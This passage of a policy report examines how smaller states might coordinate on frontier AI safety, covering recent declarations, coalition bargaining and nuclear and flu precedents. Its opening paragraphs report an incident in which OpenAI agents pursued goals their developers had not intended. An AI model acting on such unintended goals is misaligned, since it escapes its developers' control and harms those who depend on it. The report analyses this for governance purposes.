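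Their criticism of the framing is partly fair. The UN's press release acknowledges that the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity, but then calls the agents' own goals the "more insidious and grave concern", which directs attention away from the company's decisions. Still, the two explanations are compatible. OpenAI could have contained its agents better, and the agents still did things their developers had not intended.

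The difference matters to a small government because the two explanations call for different kinds of work. Liability requires courts, lawyers and a law that reaches a foreign company, while research into how training produces unwanted goals requires specialists the government does not have. If the government can do only one of these, liability is more realistic, and the brief would have been more useful to it if it had said more about liability.

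The Panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR and wider research instead of conducting its own investigation of the incident. It could do little else because it has no power to demand a company's records. If OpenAI had disclosed less, every government that depends on the Panel would have known less about the incident, including those that never deal with OpenAI directly.

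Those governments hold some of the missing evidence. The Panel points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Australia has its own records of the Medicare breach, and other countries may have had incidents that nobody has connected. A government can start collecting such reports long before it can test a frontier model. It needs a few people who can tell an ordinary software fault from an agent working around its instructions, and an agreement with other governments about what to record.

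## Coalitions of states that do not host the leading developers

A developer can easily ignore one small government that asks for an incident record or early access to a model. Several governments asking together are harder to ignore, and they can share the cost of the specialists they need to use what they receive. Partner states debated such coalitions throughout 2026, and in the autumn many of them signed joint demands on developers.

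### Pooling, common tests and joint bargaining

Partner states that pool staff and money could run one good testing team instead of many weak ones. Twenty governments could match the British institute's annual budget of about £66 million by paying a modest £3.3 million each. Merging the existing small institutes would achieve much less. The Australian, Canadian and Singaporean budgets together come to under a quarter of the British one at recent exchange rates, if Canada's share includes only its 2024 funding.

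A developer might also prefer a joint team, because it could send an unreleased model to one secure building instead of 20. But the members would have to agree on where to base the team, whose citizens could work there, who chooses the tests and who sees the results. The host country would gain most, since the specialists would live there and could advise its ministries informally. A member whose questions were always dealt with last would probably stop funding the team. Each member would also need a few people at home to work out what the results meant for its hospitals and banks.

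Common tests cost less. Governments agree on what to test and how to report the scores, and then accept one another's results. Developers have a reason to take part because they face one set of tests instead of 20. Governments could give them another by refusing to buy untested models. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a study by the American think tank Brookings, recommends binding and reciprocal public procurement for the related purpose of giving middle powers' own AI companies dependable customers. Common testing fails if one government buys a cheaper model that has not been tested, or if governments settle for tests that every product already passes. Governments also have to keep some test questions secret so that developers cannot train their models on them.

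Joint bargaining requires something the other side wants, a demand it can meet, and members who turn down separate deals. Middle powers do have something to offer. According to Brookings, Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the machines that print computer chips, much of the memory that AI processors use, and other equipment on which American technology depends. Brookings nevertheless advises against using these supplies to apply pressure. It expects that even a cautious coalition could provoke the United States, which might attach conditions to sales of advanced chips or use its security relationships to discourage members.

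Large coalitions are hard to hold together when the other side can make separate offers to their members. Suppose each member has a 90 per cent chance of refusing a tempting offer, independently of the others. The chance that every member refuses is then 53 per cent (0.9⁶) in a coalition of six, and 12 per cent in a coalition of 20. A bargaining group therefore does better with a few members that the other side really needs, or with a demand so easy to meet that nobody bothers to break the group up. Two weeks' notice of a dangerous model is such a demand, whereas a halt to development would be too large.

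### Who signed, and who stayed out

On 21 September 2026, a group led by Norway and Finland published a one-page statement on frontier models. Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 states signed it, according to the official list in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026): Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The president of the European Commission also signed.

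The two leading states, the United States and China, did not sign, nor did Britain, France, Japan, South Korea or India. Five of the Network's ten members did. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that the signatories include democracies such as Australia and non-democracies such as Singapore and the Emirates. They all depend on models whose development they do not control, and this common problem explains the group, since common values cannot.

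Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security, but official lists of its signatories differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian prime minister's office named six, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026).

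The shorter list is almost certainly right. The day after the meeting, Japan's chief cabinet secretary said the country had not joined the document because the government did not want to commit to a particular approach yet (ASCII.jp, *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及*, 2026). The Dutch list also exactly matches the countries whose leaders attended, France and eight others, as named by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan in November 2026, so Dutch officials may have copied the attendance list. If so, Britain and Sierra Leone, like Japan, attended without signing.

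Of the six states listed, only France had not already signed the Call for Control. The main novelty was that companies signed. Canada's list has ten: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, also signed. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Al Bayan found no official EU representative among the participants, which is odd for a meeting about testing models, since the Commission has the strongest legal claim to test them.

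Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November as an agreement for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. The Compact is still only a proposal, and no state has signed it. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the Compact could cover the home governments of all the leading developers. Kenya, Norway, Singapore and most of the other states that signed the Call for Control are not G20 members and would need an invitation to take part.

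### What the three texts ask for

| | Call for Control (September 2026) | Paris Call (November 2026) | Manchester Compact (proposed November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator access | Mandatory testing before deployment; "sufficient access" for qualified evaluators | Developers support independent evaluation where appropriate, in line with existing arrangements | Independent experts can check how developers manage risks |
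| Incident reports | Governments share reports of serious incidents | Common classification of incidents; timely sharing between governments and companies | Developers report incidents quickly |
| Scientific capacity for all regions | Countries in all regions have access to capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation | The Network can make methods and results more accessible across regions | Not among the four principles; Britain offers other countries its institute's expertise |
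| New money | None | None | None announced for the Compact |
| Deadline | None | None | G20 summit on 27–28 November 2027 |
| Enforcement | None; states to explore a new international institution | None of its own; refers to national authorities | None proposed so far |

The Paris Call is weaker on access than the Call for Control. The September signatories wanted testing to be mandatory. In Paris, where the developers also signed, the signatories promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". Britain already has such arrangements with the major developers. This wording gives a country without them no right to access a model, and a company can refuse it access without breaking the commitment.

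In another passage, which could matter more, the signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, but they do not specify which nation's authorities count. If Canada adopted a testing standard, it could argue that OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to follow it. The companies could reply that they had meant US authorities. A government that wants to use the passage would do well to raise this question before it needs to rely on the commitment.

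The Paris Call is more specific about sharing results. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a public repository that might hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and risk assessments. This would immediately help a ministry with two or three specialists, which could compare models without negotiating with anyone. Governments can do most of this themselves, because they can publish their own institutes' findings unless a contract with a developer forbids it. The text sets no date for the repository and names nobody to run it.

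The signatories are more cautious in their commitments on incidents. They want to agree on how to classify incidents and to share timely information about serious ones, but they promise only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Developers promise to have ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, and governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. These channels may be the cheapest source of information for a government without testers, although most of the people with something to report live in the United States.

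Only the Call for Control makes scientific capacity in every region an aim in itself. It assigns this work to "governments and regional organisations" but sets out no budget or programme. Its signatories also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds, which the document does not define.

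Burnham's four principles are that people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, that developers disclose risks and incidents, that independent experts can check their work, and that AI serves the public good. The British institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain's budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but this money is for domestic use. The offer to share the institute's expertise with other countries specifies no funding or staff numbers, so it is impossible to tell how many requests the institute could accept. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the dates of the summit at which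 Burnham hopes to reach agreement, and The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he admitted the world could not wait that long to act.

### A declaration without teeth

The French AI safety organisation CeSIA (Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA) complained that the Paris Call had no enforcement power and set no shared limits on risk, Stanciuc reports. Signatories might, for example, agree not to release a model without stronger safeguards if its skill at hacking or biology exceeds a set level. Without a shared limit, each company still decides for itself how much risk to accept, and two companies can reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models while both honour the declaration.

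Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, made a similar point. He agreed with the declaration's contents but thought they would achieve nothing without regulators to follow them up, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*. Signatories cannot sue each other over the text or fine companies for ignoring it.

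These critics are right about the promises that require sacrifices from developers. A company under pressure to launch before a competitor has little reason to delay for an evaluator if the only penalty is embarrassment. The objection is weaker for the repository and the common reporting format, which mostly need a few officials with time to do the work. If the repository is still empty by mid-2027, lack of enforcement is unlikely to be the reason.

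Stronger terms would also have drawn fewer signatures. Japan did not sign even this text, and France had just failed to get the G7 to agree to something more practical. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, held two meetings with other G7 ministers in September and October to set up a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information on incidents. The United States refused to join the other six in a joint statement and asked to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026). An unnamed White House official called the plan vague and feared needless bureaucracy.

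France could propose the group to the other five G7 governments, without the United States. Together they have several institutes and a good deal of money, though they would have to get most of the models from American companies. Le Hénanff planned to try the G7 again in December and to pursue the idea in Europe with INESIA, the French evaluation institute.

### Building models together or checking other people's

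Some proposals would use the coalition to build AI instead of testing it. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, published *Capability club* before India's AI summit in February 2026. The paper proposes that the EU found a club with countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would do joint research on cheaper routes to frontier AI, give one another access to their computing centres, and offer poorer countries an alternative to American and Chinese products. According to ECFR, the United States and China together released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, while the rest of the world released 13.

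ECFR would leave governance for later because it thinks most middle powers are more interested in innovation, citing Japan's innovation-focused AI law and India's light regulation. This was a fair reading in early 2026, and neither country signed the Call for Control in September. But 20 other governments did, so a club that waited for Japan and India would also have delayed the willing majority.

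If a coalition had its own frontier model, its testers could examine every version during training, and no foreign government could cut off their access. Member states would still need access to American and Chinese models, which their citizens would go on using and which criminals could use against them. The coalition would also add a competitor to the race that worries many safety researchers.

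Cost is the larger obstacle. Brookings estimates that even an effort limited to physical and industrial AI, such as robotics, would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could supply tens of billions. Five American companies were expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. A coalition would also still depend partly on American technology. Noetra, a Japanese project that Brookings considers a promising start, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

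Brookings recommends "modular sovereignty", under which middle powers pool only what requires scale and keep control of local uses. Its list of things to pool includes computing, some large training runs and testing, which is by far the cheapest. A coalition that cannot raise hundreds of billions for models could still afford a joint testing team, and could start testing before its members agreed on where to put the data centres.

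Safety researchers have also proposed a joint development project. In 2025, Bengio, CeSIA and several European and British research centres wrote a blueprint for multinational AI development, which calls on states to pool computing, data and talent, according to the Paris Peace Forum (2025). Smaller groups have already begun to cooperate. Canada and Germany signed a declaration of intent on AI in February 2026 and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). The alliance covers advanced technologies in general, so safety research will have to compete for attention with projects that promise jobs.

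### Britain or Canada as coordinator

Chatham House, a British think tank, argued in October 2026 that Britain should drive coordination among middle powers and lead on AI security. Britain has the institute that most partners already work with. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had promised in April to work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

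Kendall also insisted that this would not weaken Britain's close relationship with the United States, but the two aims are hard to reconcile. Chatham House described Britain as "noticeably absent" from the Call for Control. According to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*, Burnham used a speech at the UN that month to promise to seek a single global set of principles and standards through the G20, and to announce a new partnership with the United States to defend critical infrastructure with AI. British ministers have not said why they stayed out of the Norwegian and Finnish text. They may have preferred their own initiative or wanted to avoid irritating Washington during the dispute over access to new models.

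A coordinator that depends on American goodwill for access will be careful about leading a campaign that Washington dislikes, but it may also be the only one that Washington listens to. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Britain could improve its position by backing specialised companies, such as the chip designers Fractile and OLIX, that would give it something to offer the United States. Such companies take years to grow, and an American competitor may buy them first.

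Canada is the other candidate. In a widely noticed speech at Davos in January 2026, its prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to work together. In June, policy advisers and officials met at the British High Commission in Ottawa and discussed a middle-power authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports their views without naming them, as the meeting's rules required. One adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, so Canada needed a coalition. The adviser also complained that little had followed from the Davos speech.

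The advocates' best argument was a report from one of them, who had returned from California, that people at the leading developers were very worried about the pace of development, did not consider the American government reliable, and wanted middle powers to step in. The account is second-hand and its sources are anonymous, and employees do not decide what their companies do. But it fits with what happened in Paris in November, when several developers signed a text that their own government did not.

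Canada has since signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, also called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI in a speech at Chatham House in the autumn. Canada can convene other governments with less risk than Britain of seeming to speak for Washington, but its institute is much smaller. Canada could therefore gather the governments while Britain supplies the methods.

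### The case for pressure and Leicht's case against it

The boldest proposal came from two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI. According to the policy writer Anton Leicht, their paper proposes that middle powers jointly force the United States to make concessions on safety, if necessary by threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. In his early 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls the paper admirably honest because he thinks nothing milder could make the US government restrain its developers.

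Leicht also thinks the plan would fail. It leaves the members no way to back down, and each could gain a lot by making a separate deal. Governments already short of money and worried about their security would hardly risk both for a global mission. Threatening sabotage would also turn a safety campaign into a hostile act against a military ally of most members, and would rule out joint research for years.

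Leicht extends the argument to gentler methods. He expects the EU to relax its AI Act whenever a rule seriously troubles a developer, since the company can ask the American government to intervene. The UN, he argues, cannot impose anything on a great power. He also thinks foreign rules work best when few politicians are paying attention and mid-level officials can settle the details, and that AI is now far too prominent for that. In his view, such campaigns also do harm, because they let American opponents dismiss safety measures as European imports and make safety advocates look indifferent to their own countries' interests.

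Leicht would rather have these advocates help middle powers cope with AI that others build. Criminals may attack rich middle powers first, because their citizens have money and their governments have done little to prepare. The United States might respond to fears of misuse by regulating the models, but a government that cannot do this has to pay for defences. European rearmament provides both a budget and a reason for those defences. Middle powers also need a plan for an economy in which income moves from their workers to American companies that they cannot easily tax.

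His distinction matters for a small government, because ten specialists cannot both negotiate with foreign developers and prepare the country's hospitals for an attack.

### How the argument has held up

Much of what happened later in 2026 supports Leicht. The United States cut off foreigners' access to two models in June without consulting its allies, and turned down the French testing group in the autumn. In September, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). No developer is known to have changed how it trains a model because a coalition of middle powers asked.

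The case for his advice about defence is also growing stronger. Burnham said in November that AI tools had enabled an attack that forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Britain's cyber agency received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Investigators had not established who attacked the department, and the rise in reports may partly reflect greater awareness. Even so, it would be unwise for any government to wait for an international agreement before strengthening its systems.

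Other events suggest that outsiders have more influence than Leicht's argument implies. He expected greater public attention to make outside influence harder, but a summer of accidents with AI agents helped persuade 20 governments to sign the Call for Control, and Australia began planning penalties for developers. Two of the most important American developers then accepted public commitments in Paris. The EU's cyber agency obtained a powerful model after long negotiations, and Britain recovered its access after lobbying Washington. These gains are limited, and most are voluntary.

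Part of the disagreement disappears if one distinguishes influence over how developers build models from information about models they have built. Leicht's evidence is mostly about influence. A test before launch, a warning about a new hacking ability or a timely incident report need not change the model, but a health ministry can use it to decide which systems to repair and how soon. Evaluator access helps a country prepare, so it belongs in the programme of domestic resilience that Leicht recommends. It is also much easier for a developer to grant than a change in its research plans.

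A coalition that accepted Leicht's main point would therefore drop demands to slow or redirect development, which it cannot enforce, and bargain for information instead. It would spend most of its own money on defences and on people who could use the information. Leicht thinks middle powers might once again influence how others develop AI if they first became strong enough by pursuing their own interests. Many safety advocates would answer that the most dangerous models may arrive before any middle power has gained that strength. Neither side can settle this without knowing how fast AI will advance.

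### Coalitions led by the United States

Partner states can also join a US-led coalition. According to BetaKit, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for such a coalition against the risks of AI at the G7 summit in France in June 2026, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. The summit included a working lunch with business leaders on the "safe, fast and efficient deployment" of AI. University of Toronto (2026) lists India, Kenya and South Korea among the partner countries.

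Such a coalition would have the great advantage of including the government with the most power over the developers. A promise from the US government to share test results would be worth more to Kenya than signatures from 20 countries with no results to share. But the idea came with no published research programme, and the US government refused in the autumn to join a G7 testing group, which suggests that it was not eager to lead one on those terms.

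The United States founded Pax Silica in December 2025 with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other things AI needs. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories, including the EU, though France had at first not wanted the EU to join, according to Brookings. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports that American officials at a June summit promoted policies that favour growth over restrictions and committed $50 million in foreign assistance. The $50 million is about five times the yearly budget of the US centre.

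On 15 November, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only three of them had signed the Call for Control. Anews cites a report that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to follow within days, which would increase the overlap. States evidently do not see the two kinds of agreement as alternatives.

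The members propose five working groups: pro-innovation policy; AI adoption; supply chains; "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs; and security and resilience. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) carries the American announcement, which uses the government's new term "super intelligence" for AI. Only the last group comes near safety research, and a country can meet the aims of all five without testing whether a model deceives its users. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes the declaration's security concerns as theft, smuggling, and attacks on ports, power supplies and networks.

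Pax Silica could still help safety research indirectly. Developers and leading states hesitate to share models with partners whose networks are easy to break into. If the security group produced a common standard and helped members meet it, a partner institute could cite its compliance when asking for access. The group would have to include AI institutes in its work, but the announcement does not provide for this.

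The United States has meanwhile discussed safety more directly with China. Bessent said in November that the two governments would work on ways to warn each other about safety problems and to share methods of testing advanced systems, VOA reports. An emergency mechanism they had discussed in September was not yet working. Partner states are not part of these talks, though an accident serious enough for Washington to warn Beijing about would probably concern them too. Asking for the same warnings would be a modest first demand for a coalition.

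Membership of an American-led group may come with conditions. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning that states could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is not known whether the department sent the letter. The probable target was an AI cooperation organisation that China had launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation, and it later signed the Call for Control. Brookings points out that the draft never names China, so Washington could apply the same words to an independent coalition of middle powers. A joint testing team that shared its methods with the US centre would be harder to call a rival than a group that aimed to replace American models.

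## What earlier scientific partnerships between unequal states show

Governments have worked together on AI safety for only about three years, so nobody yet knows which of their arrangements will last. Scientists from states with unequal technical capacity have worked together for much longer on nuclear weapons, flu and other dangers. In some of these partnerships, the weaker side helped design the work and later taught others, but in other cases it supplied much of the labour and led very little.

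### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

Inspectors who watch a country take apart a nuclear warhead could learn how to build one. This is a particular problem if the inspectors come from a country without nuclear weapons, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear-armed states from helping such countries build them. In 2005 Britain offered to study the problem with any interested state. Norway accepted, and their joint research, the UK-Norway Initiative, began in 2007.

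Britain contributed scientists from its Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes the country's warheads. Norway contributed four laboratories with experience in reactors, radiation protection, defence research and seismology. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that specialises in verification, took part as an independent observer. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), by the two governments, states that no nuclear-armed state had ever tried to do such research with a state without nuclear weapons.

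The partners built an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and reports only a yes or no. A detector records the gamma rays from a sealed container, and an electronic unit compares their energies with those of the material the host has declared. A green light means the container holds enough of that material, and a red light means it does not. The device then deletes the measurements.

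Each side would have had reason to distrust a device the other had built alone, because a host could rig it to show green every time and inspectors could hide a recorder in it. The partners therefore designed the device together from ordinary commercial parts, and each country built a prototype. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then examine the one removed.

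Britain and Norway rehearsed the inspection of a nuclear bomb's dismantlement in Norway, in a mock weapons laboratory that contained no secrets. The two countries swapped roles. The Norwegians played "Torland", a nuclear-armed state that was dismantling a bomb, and the British played inspectors from "Luvania", which had no nuclear weapons. Because the hosts were Norwegian, they could not accidentally reveal a British weapon design. Radioactive cobalt replaced the plutonium.

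The exercise in June 2009 tested managed access, the procedures a host uses to let outsiders into a sensitive site. The inspectors handed in their phones and watches, went through a metal detector and took notes on numbered pads that the hosts checked afterwards. The hosts covered sensitive equipment and took the measurements themselves while the inspectors watched. To detect tampering, the inspectors put glue containing glitter on each seal and later compared photographs of the glitter's random pattern.

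The information barrier gave the right answer all four times. The seals worked less well, since some peeled off the painted walls and vehicles were almost impossible to seal. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts, and some could have taken measurements unsupervised. The exercise also left unsolved a more basic problem, which the partners called the "initialization problem". A green light showed that the declared material was in the container, but nothing proved that the object had been a real bomb to begin with.

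AI testers have a similar problem, because a developer can let an institute test one version of a model and then sell another. An institute that has the model's file can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, which is much more reliable than glitter. But a tester who can only exchange messages with a company's server cannot tell which version is producing the replies. Even a matching hash does not show which version the company's customers are using.

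In December 2010 the partners moved to a site at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, and this time the Norwegians were the inspectors. The hosts had instructions to put security first and volunteer no information. They provided no building plans and would not discuss how the warhead container was made. Fire and explosives rules also reduced the time available for inspection. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, reports that the inspectors left without full knowledge of the building or a suitable plan for monitoring it.

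Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, writes that the Norwegians still saw the visit as a useful turning point because it convinced them that British worries about secrecy were genuine. The two governments concluded that hosts and inspectors should agree on detailed procedures before a visit, since a cautious host will restrict anything improvised. They also recommended asking why each piece of information is secret. A host might safely tell a treaty partner about some of a site's physical security, but never about the design of a warhead. An AI institute could ask the same question of a developer that marks everything confidential.

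By 2012 the device could measure real plutonium. It showed only whether the ratio of two isotopes was above an agreed threshold, not the exact composition, which a host might want to keep secret. The partners later published the complete design but stressed that the device was a research tool and not ready for real inspections. Plant finds that other researchers have discussed and analysed it but have not made it central to their work.

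Plant is also sceptical about the partnership's technical importance. During the same years Britain did far more with the United States, and in 2011 the two countries took apart a realistic mock warhead that contained real fissile material. In Plant's view, the early work with Norway mattered mainly because it happened at all. Many members of the governing Labour Party opposed nuclear weapons, and the research also let ministers show progress towards disarmament while keeping Britain's own arsenal. Britain thus had a private reason to continue, as one would expect from the theory of alliances.

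Norway gained experience that it could not have got alone, and the British acknowledged that Norwegian scientists had challenged some of their long-standing opinions. In 2015 the two countries joined Sweden and the United States in a larger group, the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, which held a two-week exercise at a former British nuclear weapons base in 2017. Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority, DSA (2024), reports that about 40 people from the four countries met at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024 to practise continuous monitoring of nuclear sites. The larger group has been less open. When Plant wrote, it had published no detailed report on the 2017 exercise, whereas Britain and Norway had published detailed reports of their own.

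### Twenty years of seismology before a test ban

A ban on nuclear tests achieves little if a country can test underground undetected. Seismic waves are the best evidence of such a test, but in the 1950s governments could not rely on the testing state's own account of how far the waves travelled. After an American test in 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected it no more than 400 kilometres away, a figure that would have made a ban look almost impossible to monitor. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that scientists protested and that the estimate then rose to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording in Alaska, though that recording also contained many other signals of similar size.

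Government experts discussed the problem at occasional meetings until 1973. That July, two young researchers from Sweden's defence research establishment, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that such meetings would never produce a working system. Sweden, which had no nuclear weapons, proposed a permanent group with a clear mandate, and the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976. Over the group's 20 years, its chairmen were both Swedes, first Ulf Ericsson and then Dahlman, and its scientific secretary was a Norwegian, Frode Ringdal.

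The United States and the Soviet Union had carried out most of the world's nuclear tests, but other countries had land in useful places for detecting them. Norway's geology was good for recording Soviet tests, so in 1968 the United States agreed to pay for a large array of seismic instruments there. In April 1976 the American funding agency announced that its priorities had changed and that it would pay only for a smaller array. The staff of NORSAR, the Norwegian institution that ran the array, then worked with American scientists on a new, compact design, which opened in 1985 and became the model for stations in other countries, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. All three worked at NORSAR and tell its history as a success. Still, the institution survived the cut because its staff could by then invent something that the Americans wanted.

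The group planned a system in which each country ran its own stations and sent the results to common data centres. For every tremor, a station would report a few readings, such as when the waves arrived and how strong they were. It would send the full recording only on request, because the telex lines of the 1970s carried about 80 bits a second. Most of the data in the trials came from natural earthquakes, so no government had to reveal anything about its bombs.

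The first large trial, in 1984, mainly used the short readings, which countries sent over the lines of the world's weather services. In the second, in 1991, countries also exchanged full recordings. NORSAR's *Regional detection performance during GSETT-2* (1991) records that 34 countries supplied data from 60 stations for 42 days. Experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, near Washington, analysed the data. The third trial ran from January 1995 to February 2000, with more than 50 countries and a single prototype centre in Arlington. The centre's reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events, more than 50 a day.

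VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) explains why the Group of Scientific Experts lasted. It belonged to an official conference in Geneva, so governments could justify sending experts and paying for stations. But its research did not depend on political negotiations, and during the Cold War its meetings were the only multilateral disarmament talks that kept going. The drawback was a long wait for a test ban treaty. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated over one from 1977 to 1980 without concluding it, and the Geneva conference did not begin negotiating the treaty until 1994, almost 18 years after it had created the group.

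The preparation then helped the negotiators, who wanted four kinds of monitoring, because seismology was the most advanced of the four. NORSAR (1996) gives the group much of the credit. NORSAR had been part of the group and was partly praising itself, but the networks that now detect sound in air and water and radioactive particles in the air do follow the pattern of the seismic network. The United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The treaty is still not in force because 44 named countries must ratify it first and some have not, but its monitoring network has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

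The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty leaves its member states to judge whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test, so each state needs people who can interpret the data, usually at a national data centre. The prototype international data centre in Arlington brought in visiting scientists from many countries and trained analysts, many of whom later supported the treaty's permanent system. NORSAR runs Norway's national centre and gives the government details that the treaty organisation's staff are not allowed to provide. It has also helped countries in Central Asia develop the same skills, often with money from the Norwegian foreign ministry.

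Norway went from hosting an American-funded array to training others, but this took decades and steady funding, though Ringdal and colleagues report that the foreign ministry cut NORSAR's own funding for many years and did not restore it to roughly its 1999 level, adjusted for inflation, until around 2020. Members of a joint AI testing centre would likewise need people at home who could interpret its results.

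### Viruses in exchange for vaccines

The World Health Organization's flu network depends on countries sending virus samples to a small number of reference laboratories. These laboratories track how the viruses change and supply manufacturers with strains for vaccines. Indonesia, which had one of the highest death tolls from H5N1 bird flu, announced in early 2007 that it had stopped sending samples. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that foreign companies used such viruses to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford and might be unable to buy at all in a pandemic.

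Indonesia had the viruses, while richer countries had the leading laboratories and most of the vaccine factories. Its refusal to share them put pressure on governments that feared a pandemic, but also endangered Indonesia. If the virus had begun to spread easily between people, foreign laboratories might have started work on a vaccine too late, and Indonesians would probably have been among the first to fall ill.

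Governments took four years to settle the dispute. In 2011 all WHO member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework. According to *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, its purpose is to put virus sharing and benefit sharing "on an equal footing". Laboratories in the network exchange viruses under one standard contract. Companies and other outside users sign a different one, which WHO's *Influenza* describes as a legally binding advance supply contract. In it, a vaccine maker might promise WHO a share of its production in the next pandemic.

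Under WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, manufacturers of flu vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests also pay an annual contribution if they use the network. The money helps countries prepare for a pandemic and pays for part of the response if one comes.

| Result after 15 years | Amount |
|---|---|
| Supply contracts signed | More than 100 |
| Future pandemic vaccine production secured | About 11% |
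| Antiviral treatment courses secured | Up to 5 million |
| Diagnostic kits secured | 250,000 |
| Contributions collected from manufacturers | $350 million |
| Countries supported | 86 |

WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* gives these figures. The money and vaccine are a real but modest gain for countries that previously had no claim to any of the vaccine. Even if WHO had spent all $350 million on the 86 countries, each would have received an average of about $270,000 a year, and WHO keeps part of the money for emergencies. More than four-fifths of the world's people live outside the high-income countries, so 11 per cent of production would leave most of them waiting. Whether every company will deliver on time has not yet been tested in a flu pandemic.

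The framework is also narrow. It excludes seasonal flu and all other diseases (WHO, *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework*, 2022), so it gave nobody a claim to Covid-19 vaccines. In 2019 governments had to amend it to cover some indirect uses of the viruses, such as when a company pays someone else to work with them. Huvos calls it the only working system of its kind in public health, which means that governments have not managed to repeat it for other diseases in 15 years.

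In AI, the closest equivalent to the virus samples is incident records, such as Australia's records of the breach of its Medicare portal. Governments could agree now to share future records with institutes and developers in return for test results and early warnings. A government that waits until after an accident to negotiate terms will have to withhold evidence that its allies urgently need, as Indonesia did with its samples.

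### Who leads health research in poorer countries

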